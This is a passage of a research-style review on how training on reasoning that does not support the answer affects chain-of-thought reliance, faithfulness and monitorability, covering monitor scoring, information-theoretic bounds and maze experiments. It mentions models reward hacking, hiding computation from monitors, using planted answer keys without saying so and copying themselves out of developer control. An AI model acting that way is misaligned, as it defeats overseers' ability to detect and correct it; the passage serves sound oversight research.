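# Training on reasoning that does not support the final answer, and its effect on monitorability

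## What it means for reasoning to support an answer, and why overseers read it

Large language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT) or reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. Developers teach models to do this partly with examples that pair written reasoning with an answer. In some of these pairs, the reasoning does not lead to the answer. The steps may contain a mistake that the answer does not share, they may belong to a different problem, or someone may have written them to fit an answer they already had. A model trained on enough of these pairs could learn to answer without using the reasoning it has just written, and its accuracy might not suffer. But developers also read chains of thought to find out whether a model is cheating or deceiving its users, and they may learn less from them if the answers do not depend on the written reasoning.

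### How models learn to reason in writing

The practice began as a way of prompting. In 2022 researchers found that models solved more problems when prompted to work step by step, and developers soon began training them to reason this way. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a developer further trains an existing model to reproduce example texts. Each text contains a problem, a rationale (the reasoning that comes with the example) and an answer. A model can write its own rationales. In an early recipe called STaR, the model attempts many problems, and the developer trains it on the attempts that end in the right answer. Since the developer checks only the answer, a muddled rationale that happens to end correctly stays in the training data. In distillation, a closely related method, a stronger model writes the examples and a weaker one trains on them.

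In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, so it needs no example texts. A scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the high-reward attempts more likely. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, point out that the best-known published recipes mostly reward the outcome. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, earned its reward for a correct answer in the right format, whatever its reasoning contained. Such a reward favours text that helps the model reach the answer, even if that text is not a sound derivation.

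### Why developers read it

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for monitoring the reasoning that models write. A monitor is a person or another model that reads chains of thought and flags signs of misbehaviour, so that someone can block or review an action before it does damage. The paper gives two reasons to expect monitoring to work.

One reason to read the chain of thought is necessity, meaning that models can't do some tasks without it. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that push each token (a word or piece of a word) through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer again only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back. A computation with enough consecutive steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which acts as working memory. The authors think it likely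 that many of the worst harms, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, require this kind of extended planning. The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often think out loud even when they don't need to. They have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a scoring rule, and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" when falling for a planted instruction.

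Mismatched training cannot remove the architectural limit, although training can increase how much a model gets done before it writes anything. Propensity is only a habit, and mismatched training might well weaken it. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from each. They also list ways monitoring could fail despite both. A model could use ordinary words with meanings that no reader can decode, or write harmless-looking steps while the incriminating part of the computation stays in its activations (its internal numerical state), and some harmful acts take hardly any reasoning.

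OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that RL favours chains of thought that help the model reach a high-reward answer, and gives the model no incentive to disguise them as long as the chains themselves aren't penalised. This is a reason to expect the text to be useful and candid, but the argument for usefulness holds only while the answer still depends on the text.

OpenAI already uses this kind of monitoring to catch reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring rule) and to watch agents inside the company, according to Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. In the UK AI Security Institute report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say it is common practice to have a language model review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. They also find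 that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

### Four properties that can come apart

People who ask whether a chain of thought is "good" may mean any of four things. A small problem helps separate them. Pens cost £3 each, and Mia buys four and pays with a £20 note. How much change does she get? A sound chain of thought would be "4 × 3 = 12, 20 − 12 = 8", and the answer is £8.

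**Trace validity** is whether the written steps are a correct derivation of the answer from the problem. The two steps above pass.

**Reliance** is how much the final answer changes when someone changes the chain of thought. Suppose a researcher edits the first step to read 4 × 3 = 14 and has the model continue from there. A model that relies on its text answers £6. If it still answers £8, it probably did not rely on the original trace, even though that trace was valid. A model that silently corrected the error would also answer £8, so researchers use more than one kind of edit. A loss of reliance is called decoupling.

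**Faithfulness** is whether the chain of thought reports what produced the answer. Suppose the prompt includes a line from an answer key that wrongly gives £7. The model writes "four pens cost 13, 20 − 13 = 7" and answers £7. Editing the 13 changes the answer, so the model relies on the text. But the model wrote 13 only because the key gave £7, and the chain of thought never mentions the key. If the key had given £8, the model could have written a correct derivation that also left out the key.

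**Monitorability** is how well a reader of the chain of thought can predict some property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it used the key. This depends on the reader as well as the text. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues give the example of a faithful chain of thought in French, which a monitor that knows no French can't read. A chain of thought can also be easy to follow without being fully faithful. If the model skips the multiplication and writes only "20 − 12 = 8", it leaves out part of its computation, but anyone who can multiply will follow it. OpenAI's researchers use a similar example to explain why they track monitorability and care about faithfulness only where it affects monitorability. They consider full faithfulness too strict a requirement and hard or impossible to measure.

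Reasoning can be informative to a monitor even when the answer does not depend on it. Suppose the model writes "The key says 8, so I'll go with that" and answers £8. If that sentence is deleted, the model still answers £8, because the key is still in its prompt. The sentence nevertheless tells a monitor that the model used the key. This case matters for mismatched training because it shows that decoupling reasoning from the answer does not have to prevent monitoring. Decoupling does remove one reason to expect the reasoning to be informative, which is that the model needed it to reach the answer.

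The literature does not distinguish these terms consistently. Many papers measure reliance and call the result faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) combines the two in one definition, under which the information that matters for the answer should pass from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also uses "monitorability" broadly, to cover everything an overseer can learn from actions, outputs and other evidence, including the chain of thought.

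### Kinds of mismatched pair

A mismatched pair is a training example whose reasoning does not support its final answer. With the pen problem, the main kinds look like this:

- Swapped or scrambled reasoning: the example gives the pen problem and the answer £8, but the steps in between work out the speed of a train. Such a swapped trace may be perfectly sound for its own problem. In the scrambled version the words are the right ones in a useless order, such as "12 4 = − 3 20 ×".
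- Wrong steps with a right answer: "4 × 3 = 14, 20 − 14 = 6. Answer: £8."
- Right steps with a wrong answer label: "4 × 3 = 12, 20 − 12 = 8. Answer: £6."
- A rationale written after the answer: someone hands a model the problem and the answer £8 and asks for the working, and gets "A sensible amount of change here would be 8."
- One model's reasoning joined to another model's output: model A works its way to £8, and the developer attaches the reply that model B gave separately, "She gets £6 back."

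The last two cases are less clear-cut than the others. A model that already knows the answer can write a faultless rationale, and two models can agree. The resulting example then differs from one whose reasoning produced the answer only in how it was made. Experiments are needed to find out whether that difference affects the trained model.

All of these differ from flawed reasoning that supports a wrong answer, such as "4 × 3 = 14, 20 − 14 = 6. Answer: £6." The first step is wrong, but the answer follows from the steps. A model trained on many such examples would learn bad arithmetic, but the training would still encourage it to base its answers on its reasoning. Studies that train on "incorrect reasoning" sometimes use this kind of example and sometimes use wrong steps with a right answer, which would instead discourage the model from relying on its reasoning.

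### Checking the steps

Validity is the easiest property to define but one of the hardest to test in ordinary prose, because a program cannot reliably parse free text. Puduppully and colleagues avoid this problem by using iGSM, a synthetic set of school-style word problems whose generator records every quantity in a problem and which other quantities it depends on. Their checker verifies line by line that the trace defines every name before using it, that each definition uses exactly the prescribed inputs, that the arithmetic is right, and that the last line defines the requested quantity. It separately compares the stated answer with the true one.

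In one problem, the number of organs in a manatee is its salivary glands (21) plus its ilea (18). Each salt marsh also has 21 manatees. A trace that adds manatees to ilea therefore gets the correct total, but the checker still rejects it because it compares which quantities each step uses, not just their values. A human skimming the numbers would probably miss the error. However, the checker ignores which operation combines two quantities, so it can occasionally pass a trace that ends in a wrong answer.

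### Editing the reasoning

To measure how much a model relies on its reasoning, researchers alter the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran four such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, mostly on one 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut the chain of thought off after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. They had another model write a mistaken version of one sentence and let the original model continue from there. They reworded the chain to check whether its exact phrasing carried hidden information. They also replaced it with rows of dots to check whether the model benefited from the extra computing time rather than the content.

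In one of their problems, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The model originally chose 7.2%. When they changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer clearly depended on the reasoning here, but this dependence varied widely across tasks. Cutting the reasoning short changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, and the dots did not improve accuracy.

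On the easiest set of science questions, the model scored 96% both with and without a chain of thought. It had little need for the reasoning, so low reliance there is no sign of damage. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models relied less on their reasoning on most of the tasks they studied. Any training that makes a model better at a task may therefore lower its reliance, whether or not the training includes mismatched pairs. To attribute lower reliance to the mismatched pairs, an experimenter needs to train a second model in the same way on matched pairs and test both models on the same questions. It also helps to test out of distribution, on problems unlike the training examples, such as longer or harder ones, which a model is less likely to solve without reasoning.

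Low reliance on the reasoning does not establish whether it is faithful, either. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning "post-hoc" when the model produces it after the conclusion is already certain. They note that a post-hoc account can still be true, though there are fewer reasons to believe it.

### Planting hints

A hint test measures faithfulness more directly. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the standard procedure. The researcher records the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then picks a different option at random and adds a hint for it, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." Only cases where the model switches to the hinted option count. Each scores 1 if the new chain of thought mentions the hint in substance and 0 if it does not. The switch shows that the hint affected the answer, so a chain of thought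 that omits the hint leaves out part of the reason for the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava object that a chain of thought that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being false, since it compresses a great deal of computation into a few sentences. The hint can also influence the answer through the text without being mentioned, by steering the model towards considerations that favour C. In their experiments, some chains that failed the hint test passed a reliance test, because replacing the text with dots changed the answer. They also sampled many chains for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. For some hints, this happened much more often than a single sample would suggest.

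This argument is persuasive about the word "faithful" but less reassuring for oversight. A monitor usually sees only the one chain of thought that the model actually wrote. If the monitor needs to detect use of the hint, an innocent omission hides it as well as a deliberate one would.

### Scoring the monitor

The natural way to measure monitorability is to give a monitor the reasoning text and count its mistakes. Guan and colleagues do this in three kinds of setting. In some, they add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the model. In others, they use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known routes to the solution, and check whether the monitor can find one of them in the chain of thought. In the rest, the outcome reveals the behaviour. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the model's code still passes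 all the tests, the model must have tampered with something.

Their score is called g-mean². It is the product of two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases of misbehavior that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. In an invented example, a model answers 250 questions with an answer key in view and uses the key on 50 of them. The monitor flags 40 of those 50, a rate of 0.8, and doesn't flag 180 of the other 200, a rate of 0.9. Its g-mean² is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flips a coin gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that never flags anything gets zero, even though it would be right on 200 of the 250 questions.

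The score is also designed not to depend on how often models misbehave. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that a later model uses the key on only 10 of the 250 questions, and the monitor detects this just as well as before. It flags 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 24 of the other 240. F1, a common measure that combines the share of misbehavior flagged with the share of flags that are correct, falls from 0.73 to 0.38, while g-mean² stays at 0.72. This stability is needed when comparing a model before and after training, because the training may well change how often the model cheats.

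When a test uses hints, the monitor's sensitivity score must be adjusted because a model sometimes picks the hinted option by chance. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model guessing among four options picks the hinted one 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. At least 60 of those 85 points must be due to the hint, so a monitor gets the maximum sensitivity score if it flags at least 71% of the answers that match the hint. When the hint has almost no effect, the result of this calculation is mostly noise. OpenAI's researchers later found that such noise largely explained an apparent fall in monitorability late in one RL run, and they changed the method to screen out such cases.

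Even a clean score applies only to the model and monitor tested. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two case studies. In one, a jury of three language models graded security analyses written by other models. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On one model's analyses, their verdicts matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always giving the most common grade would have scored 53%. They unanimously accepted an account of a memory overflow that could not happen. Two human graders with the same material agreed with each other far better than the jury agreed with either, so the poor grading was at least partly due to the jury itself, not a lack of information.

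In the other study, a monitor correctly identified the questions on which an authority's hint had changed the model's answer. A simple rule that used only the final answers also identified them, so the monitor's success didn't show that the chain of thought had helped. Guan and colleagues guard against this problem by running the same monitor on the chain of thought alone, on the actions and answers alone, and on everything. In their tests, monitors given only the chain of thought did much better than monitors given only the actions and answers.

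### The question

Training on mismatched pairs can harm oversight in two steps: it may make a model rely less on its reasoning, and lower reliance may make the model harder to monitor. The first step can happen without the second. A model may stop needing its reasoning but keep writing informative text out of habit, as with the model that openly copied the answer key. Monitorability can also fall without a drop in reliance if the model learns to write in a way that the monitor interprets poorly. According to *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), it is unclear whether the usual ways of training reasoning, including RL and distillation, make chains of thought more faithful or only more useful. Few experiments measure both steps in the same model, so most of the evidence bears on only one of them.

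## Why mismatched examples could teach a model to bypass its reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict its training examples, one token at a time. If the reasoning in those examples doesn't help predict the answers, the model may learn to predict them from the prompt instead. This is the main theoretical reason to expect mismatched examples to decouple a model's answers from its reasoning.

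### The training loss

Call the prompt X, the reasoning C and the answer A. Training reduces a number called the loss. Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025) write out the standard SFT version in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Each token of the response adds −log p to the loss, where p is the probability that the model gave that token after seeing the prompt and all the earlier tokens. A token that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing, and a token to which it gave a 50% chance adds 0.69. For a single example, the sum splits at the point where the reasoning ends:

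loss = −log p(C | X) − log p(A | X, C)

The reasoning term, −log p(C | X), falls as the model gets better at producing similar reasoning for similar prompts. The answer term, −log p(A | X, C), falls as the model gets better at predicting the answer from the prompt and the reasoning. The answer term is the one that matters for reliance, because it determines what the model learns to do with reasoning already in its context.

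Averaged over the training data, the answer term is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies in the data. Any other probabilities add a penalty, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Now suppose a developer has swapped the reasoning at random, so that the pen problem comes with a calculation about a train. For anyone who knows the prompt, the reasoning carries no further information about the answer. In statistical terms, C and A are independent given X, so

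p(A | X, C) = p(A | X)

In the best possible predictor, the probability of each answer therefore doesn't depend on the reasoning. A model whose answer still depends on the train calculation has a higher loss, because it is responding to noise.

The same reasoning gives the largest saving that a model can make by reading C:

I(A; C | X) = H(A | X) − H(A | X, C)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty about the answer, and I is the conditional mutual information between the answer and the reasoning. This mutual information is zero when the reasoning traces are randomly swapped.

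Some developers apply the loss only to the answer tokens and keep the reasoning in the model's context. This does not change the best predictor of the answer, so the model has the same incentive to ignore swapped reasoning. However, all of the training signal now comes from the answer. In ordinary SFT, a 5-token answer after a 500-token rationale supplies about 1% of the terms in the loss.

Computing the loss only on the answer also means that the model is no longer trained to write the mismatched reasoning. With the full loss, a model could learn to write about trains when someone asks about pens, and any reader would notice. A model trained only on the answer could go on writing sensible arithmetic about pens while learning to answer without using it, which would be much harder to spot.

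Shi and colleagues compared the two losses on ordinary datasets. Training only on answers improved accuracy for four of five models but often damaged the format of the output. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B-Base followed the required format 59% of the time, compared with 99.8% when the loss also covered the reasoning. They did not report how much the models relied on their reasoning, so the gain in accuracy could come from using the reasoning better or from answering better without it.

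### Reasoning that is right most of the time

Often only some of the pairs in a dataset are mismatched. To see what partial mismatch does, take a question with two possible answers, yes and no. From the prompt alone, a model can tell that yes is 70% likely. The reasoning names the right answer with probability r, its reliability, and its errors have nothing to do with the prompt. If the reasoning names no, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the answer is yes after all:

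p(yes | reasoning names no) = 0.7(1 − r) / [0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r]

At r = 0.95, the chance of yes is 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.285), or about 11%. The best predictor nearly always follows the reasoning, even though the prompt favours yes. At r = 0.7, the prompt and the reasoning cancel out, and the chance is 50%. At r = 0.5, the reasoning is no more informative than a coin flip, so the chance of yes is 70%, as it would be from the prompt alone.

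| Reliability r | Chance of yes if the reasoning names yes | Chance of yes if it names no | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| 0.95 | 98% | 11% | 87 |
| 0.80 | 90% | 37% | 53 |
| 0.70 | 84% | 50% | 34 |
| 0.50 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 11% | 98% | −87 |

The last column shows reliance, which is how far the best predictor's answer moves when the reasoning changes. Reliance weakens gradually as r falls to 0.5, so even a partly mismatched dataset can do some damage. The incentive to read the reasoning shrinks even faster. The prompt leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty, and reading the reasoning removes 0.62 bits when it is 95% reliable but only 0.10 when it is 70% reliable.

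Final answers can hide this gradual change. A model that always gives its most likely answer follows the reasoning while r is above 0.7 and the prompt once r falls below it. An editing test that records only final answers could therefore show a sudden loss of reliance on the reasoning, even though the underlying probabilities changed gradually.

The 70% in this example depends on the model as well as the question. Suppose a stronger model can tell from the same prompt that yes is 95% likely. Reasoning with 95% reliability lowers that only to 50%, whereas it lowered the weaker model's 70% to 11%. The same dataset could therefore weaken reliance on reasoning more in the stronger model. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) makes a related point about documents and other material that users put in a prompt. A model that learned the answer in pretraining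 doesn't need that material, so whether a training example teaches a model to use it depends on the model.

This argument fits some kinds of mismatched pairs poorly. Random errors in the answer labels make the answer harder to predict, whether from the prompt or from the reasoning, so they do not specifically train the model to ignore the reasoning. A rationale written backwards from a known answer usually names that answer, which puts r close to 1. If such rationales cause decoupling, they must do it in some other way.

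### Two routes to an answer

The prompt of a mathematics problem normally determines one right answer. A model with unlimited computing power could always work out that answer from the prompt, so the reasoning would add no information even if every pair matched. The 70% in the example must therefore refer to what this particular model can work out before it reads the reasoning. What a model learns from its data thus depends on how difficult each way of reaching the answer is for that model.

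*Faithfulness as Information Flow* distinguishes between reaching an answer through the reasoning and reaching it directly from the prompt. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) define this distinction precisely for a small arithmetic task in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* For example, if the prompt is 2 × 9 − 19, the reasoning is the single step 18 − 19, and the answer is 96 because the numbers wrap around at 97, like hours on a clock. A "stepwise" model computes the answer only from the written step, while a "skip-step" model computes it only from the prompt.

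If every training example is correct, both methods predict every answer perfectly, and so does any mixture of them, so the loss alone can't explain why a model would learn one and not the other. Wang and colleagues found that small transformers trained on clean data learned the stepwise method. They attribute this to a preference for simple rules, since getting the answer from the written step takes one operation instead of the two needed from the prompt. When they corrupted a growing share of the written steps, the models kept using the stepwise method until the share reached a threshold, then switched sharply to answering from the prompt. The threshold was higher when the prompt was more complicated.

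That threshold is sharper than the yes-or-no example suggests. The example describes an ideal predictor, but a real model has to learn the direct route before it can use it. At low levels of corruption, the direct route would lower the loss only slightly, and Wang and colleagues observed that models kept using the stepwise method. A few bad rationales may therefore do less harm than the loss argument implies, at least when the direct route is difficult.

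A model can also use both routes at once. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) proposes a score for how much of the effect on the answer comes from the reasoning. The method disturbs the model at the reasoning tokens and, separately, as a control, then compares the resulting drops. Apart from some safeguards against noise, the score is the difference between the two drops divided by their sum. For example, hypothetical drops of 0.6 and 0.2 would give a score of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The paper calls 1 minus the score "bypass", which here is also 0.5.

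Research on reading comprehension gives some evidence that models respond to mismatched data as the loss argument predicts. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, fine-tuned models on questions paired with passages. In one version of the data, some passages were irrelevant but the target was still the correct answer, so the model had to get it from memory. Training on this data made the models more likely to ignore relevant passages. In one test, a passage about Roger Waters was altered to make the Rolling Stones his band, and the model trained on the noisy data still answered "Pink Floyd".

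Ordinary training data can have a similar effect. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek et al., 2025) found that general instruction fine-tuning first increased the reliance of Llama, Mistral and Pythia models on the supplied context and then reduced it, and traced this to properties of the training data. These studies support the argument only by analogy, because they concern text that someone else supplies, not reasoning that the model writes itself.

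### From reliance to monitoring

The loss argument is about reliance. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, connect it to monitoring. They consider a monitor that tries to predict some property Y of the model's output, such as whether its code cheats on the tests. The monitor sees the prompt and the chain of thought but not the output. They compare the best possible monitor of this kind with the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt, and call the difference in accuracy the uplift, δ. They prove that

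0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; C | X))

so the chain of thought helps only if it contains information about Y that the prompt does not. They also show that the information shared by the reasoning and the output splits into two parts:

I(A; C | X) = I(Y; C | X) + I(A; C | Y, X)

The left side is the quantity from the loss argument, measured on what the model itself writes. The right side contains the information the reasoning gives about Y and the information it gives about everything else in the output. If the left side is zero, both parts are zero and there can be no uplift. This kind of monitorability therefore requires mutual information between the reasoning and the output.

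Shared information between the chain of thought and the output is not sufficient for monitoring, because it may all be about something other than what the monitor is checking for. A chain of thought might discuss which variable names to use and never mention how the code will pass its tests. This would help a monitor predict the text of the program but not whether the program cheats.

The yes-or-no example shows that uplift can also disappear well before reliance reaches zero. If a model's reasoning and answers follow those statistics exactly, a monitor that sees only the prompt can predict the answer with 70% accuracy by always guessing yes. At 70% reliability, reading the reasoning as well cannot improve that accuracy, even though the reasoning and answer share 0.10 bits of information. At 95% reliability, reading the reasoning raises accuracy to 95%.

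Anwar and colleagues point out that tasks that require a chain of thought satisfy the necessary condition, but a chain of thought that explains an answer after the fact or contains part of the output can satisfy it too. A positive value therefore does not establish that the reasoning helped produce the answer.

Real monitors also fall short of the best possible one, and Anwar and colleagues divide the shortfall into two errors. The information gap is the KL divergence between the answers the model gives after a piece of reasoning and the answers the monitor predicts. For example, a monitor has an information gap if it predicts £8 when the model is about to answer £6. The elicitation error is the corresponding divergence between the true property of an output and the monitor's judgement of it. A monitor makes this error if it correctly predicts the model's code but fails to classify it as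 cheating.

They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, because these models are still poor at hiding messages in their reasoning. Mismatched training could widen the information gap without any hidden messages. A monitor that reads "4 × 3 = 14, 20 − 14 = 6" will predict £6, but a decoupled model answers £8. The monitor interprets the text correctly but is wrong about how the model uses it. In theory, the monitored model could close this gap by acting as its own monitor, since it would predict its own answers correctly, but the elicitation error would remain.

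### Limits of the argument

**Mismatch can be systematic.** The loss argument requires the reasoning to be uninformative, and wrong reasoning can still be informative. Suppose every rationale in a dataset makes the same slip as "4 × 3 = 14, 20 − 14 = 6", always ending 2 below the right answer. A model can learn to add 2 to the last number, so that its answers depend completely on invalid reasoning. The bottom row of the table shows the same effect, since reasoning that names the wrong answer 95% of the time is as useful to the predictor as reasoning that names the right one 95% of the time. In such cases reliance stays high, but a monitor that takes the text at face value is misled. Random swaps leave no such rule for the model to learn.

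**Some problems can't be solved without written reasoning.** Even if training encourages a model to answer directly, its architecture still limits how many consecutive steps it can take between tokens. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) estimate this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and look for the longest chain of operations between one readable token and the next. Their figures are upper bounds, since a more efficient circuit might do the same computation with a shorter chain. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the bound ranges from 4,490 operations for the smallest model analysed to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the text length adds only 20 operations to the largest model's bound.

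However, these bounds are high enough that a school word problem may fit well inside them. They also assume that the tokens remain readable and that the model has no other channel. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) warns that some designs could do a lot of thinking in hidden states alongside the text. Its main definition also counts long-term memory that people can't read.

Models do seem to rely more on their reasoning when problems are harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning and made it continue from there. The error carried through to the final answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The kind of corruption varied between these datasets, but difficulty still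 mattered when they held it fixed. Changing numbers or operators led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard. In some of the cases where the answer stayed correct, the model may have fixed the error without saying so rather than bypassed its reasoning.

If a developer trains a model on swapped traces for problems that it can't solve without written steps, neither the trace nor a direct attempt will lead it to the answer. The model can memorise the training answers or guess the most common ones, but it will get new problems wrong. The worrying outcome is a model that answers correctly without using its written reasoning, and this can arise only on problems that it can solve directly. There may be many such problems. Puduppully and colleagues found that models trained on swapped traces still solved 82% of problems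 like those in training, although they never wrote a valid trace.

**The habit may not spread.** The loss determines the best behaviour on the training data, but not what the model does elsewhere. A model fine-tuned on mismatched arithmetic could learn to ignore reasoning in general, or only when the prompt looks like those arithmetic problems. The reading-comprehension results suggest some spread, since training on irrelevant passages taught models to ignore relevant ones, but the training and test tasks were both question answering. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* proposes to make use of behaviour that depends on the prompt. It marks the training prompts that need their context, so that the model learns to pay more attention to the context when it sees the mark.

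**Reasoning can be informative without affecting the answer.** Suppose a model has decoupled completely, so its answer to any given prompt doesn't depend on the reasoning it writes. By Anwar and colleagues' result, that reasoning adds nothing for a monitor that already knows exactly how the model responds to every prompt. No real monitor knows this, so real monitors can still learn from text such as the open admission that the model was copying the answer key, because the key caused both the admission and the answer. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out practical advantages of this general kind, and that it may not apply when a monitor is looking for something about the model itself, such as whether it suspects it is being tested.

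Jia and Mu therefore go too far when they conclude that on easy tasks, where the model ignores its own reasoning, "the trace carries no signal". Their experiment measures whether the trace affects the answer, but the two can be linked by a shared cause even if it doesn't. Whether that link survives mismatched training depends largely on the reasoning term of the loss. Training on randomly swapped traces teaches the model to write text unrelated to the prompt, which would break this link too. Traces whose only flaw is an arithmetic error still discuss the right problem, so a model trained on them might stop using its reasoning but still mention the answer key.

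## Small models trained from scratch on reasoning that can be checked

Mismatched traces are hard to study in ordinary language models because programs can't reliably check the models' prose and outsiders rarely know what was in the training data. Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on artificial problems. A program generates each problem with its worked solution, so it can also check every step the model writes. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that training from scratch also rules out contamination, because a model never trained on internet text can't have seen the test problems there.

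### Searching mazes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search through it and the resulting path. The searches used A*, a standard algorithm that keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has finished with. At each step it picks the open cell with the lowest

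f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start, and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. It closes that cell and adds the cell's free neighbours to the open list. When it closes the goal, it can read off the path. The search record lists these operations in order. For example, "create 5 7 c3 c4" adds the cell at position (5, 7), which is three steps from the start and at least four from the goal.

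The checker replays the model's trace and rejects it if a line is malformed or if the search enters a wall, closes a cell that was not on the open list, or never reaches the goal. It also rejects the trace if the search finds a different path from the one the model gives as its answer.

The models had about 380 million parameters and trained on 500,000 mazes. One set of models trained on "Wilson" mazes, which have corridors and no loops, and another on mazes with randomly scattered walls. For the swapped versions, the researchers paired each maze and its correct path with the search record of a different maze. They tested every model on 1,000 mazes of each kind, including cave-like mazes that no model had trained on.

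| Training mazes | Training traces | Accuracy on the same kind of maze | Correct paths with a valid trace | Accuracy on caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace, but they matched or beat the models trained on correct traces. They did much better on random-wall mazes, and this result held when the researchers repeated the training with different starting weights.

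On Wilson mazes, adding swapped traces raised accuracy from 10% to 83%, even though a swapped trace contains no information about the maze it accompanies. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent format matters more than meaning. The model may instead use the extra tokens for extra computation and ignore their content. Puduppully and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which models trained to write repeated filler tokens did almost as well on one task as models trained on real reasoning. That task could be split into parts and solved in parallel, and the filler did not seem to replace ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The maze study doesn't establish which explanation is right.

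Training on a mix of correct and swapped traces gave worse results than training on either alone. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy was 65% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 62% with half and 60% with three quarters, then recovered when all of them were swapped. At those three levels, the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 85% to 81%, then dropped to 30%. Wang and colleagues found a similar threshold in their arithmetic models, which changed method only after a good deal of corruption.

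Even correct traces did not teach the models to search reliably. In another test, models trained on searches of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 68% of new mazes in that range, and 88% of those solutions had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, they solved 16%, and 52% of those solutions had valid traces. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, 2025), a related study of the same kind of model, found that the length of a trace was only loosely related to how much searching a maze required, and mainly on mazes like those in training. When Valmeekam and colleagues removed all obstacles between start and goal, a model trained on Wilson mazes solved 5 of 100 problems and often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

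The advantage of swapped traces did not carry over to a pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the searches written out in English. On new Wilson mazes, it scored at least 98% whether its training traces were correct, swapped or absent. On a harder type with long corridors, it scored 99% with correct traces, 77% with swapped traces and 78% with none. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their main ones because the swapped model still greatly outperformed the original Qwen, which could hardly solve any of these mazes. But the model trained only on paths, without traces, outperformed it just as much, so the swapped traces contributed nothing.

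### Rewarding correct paths

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the small models further with GRPO, a common RL method that reinforces the better-scoring attempts at each problem. The score usually depends only on the answer.

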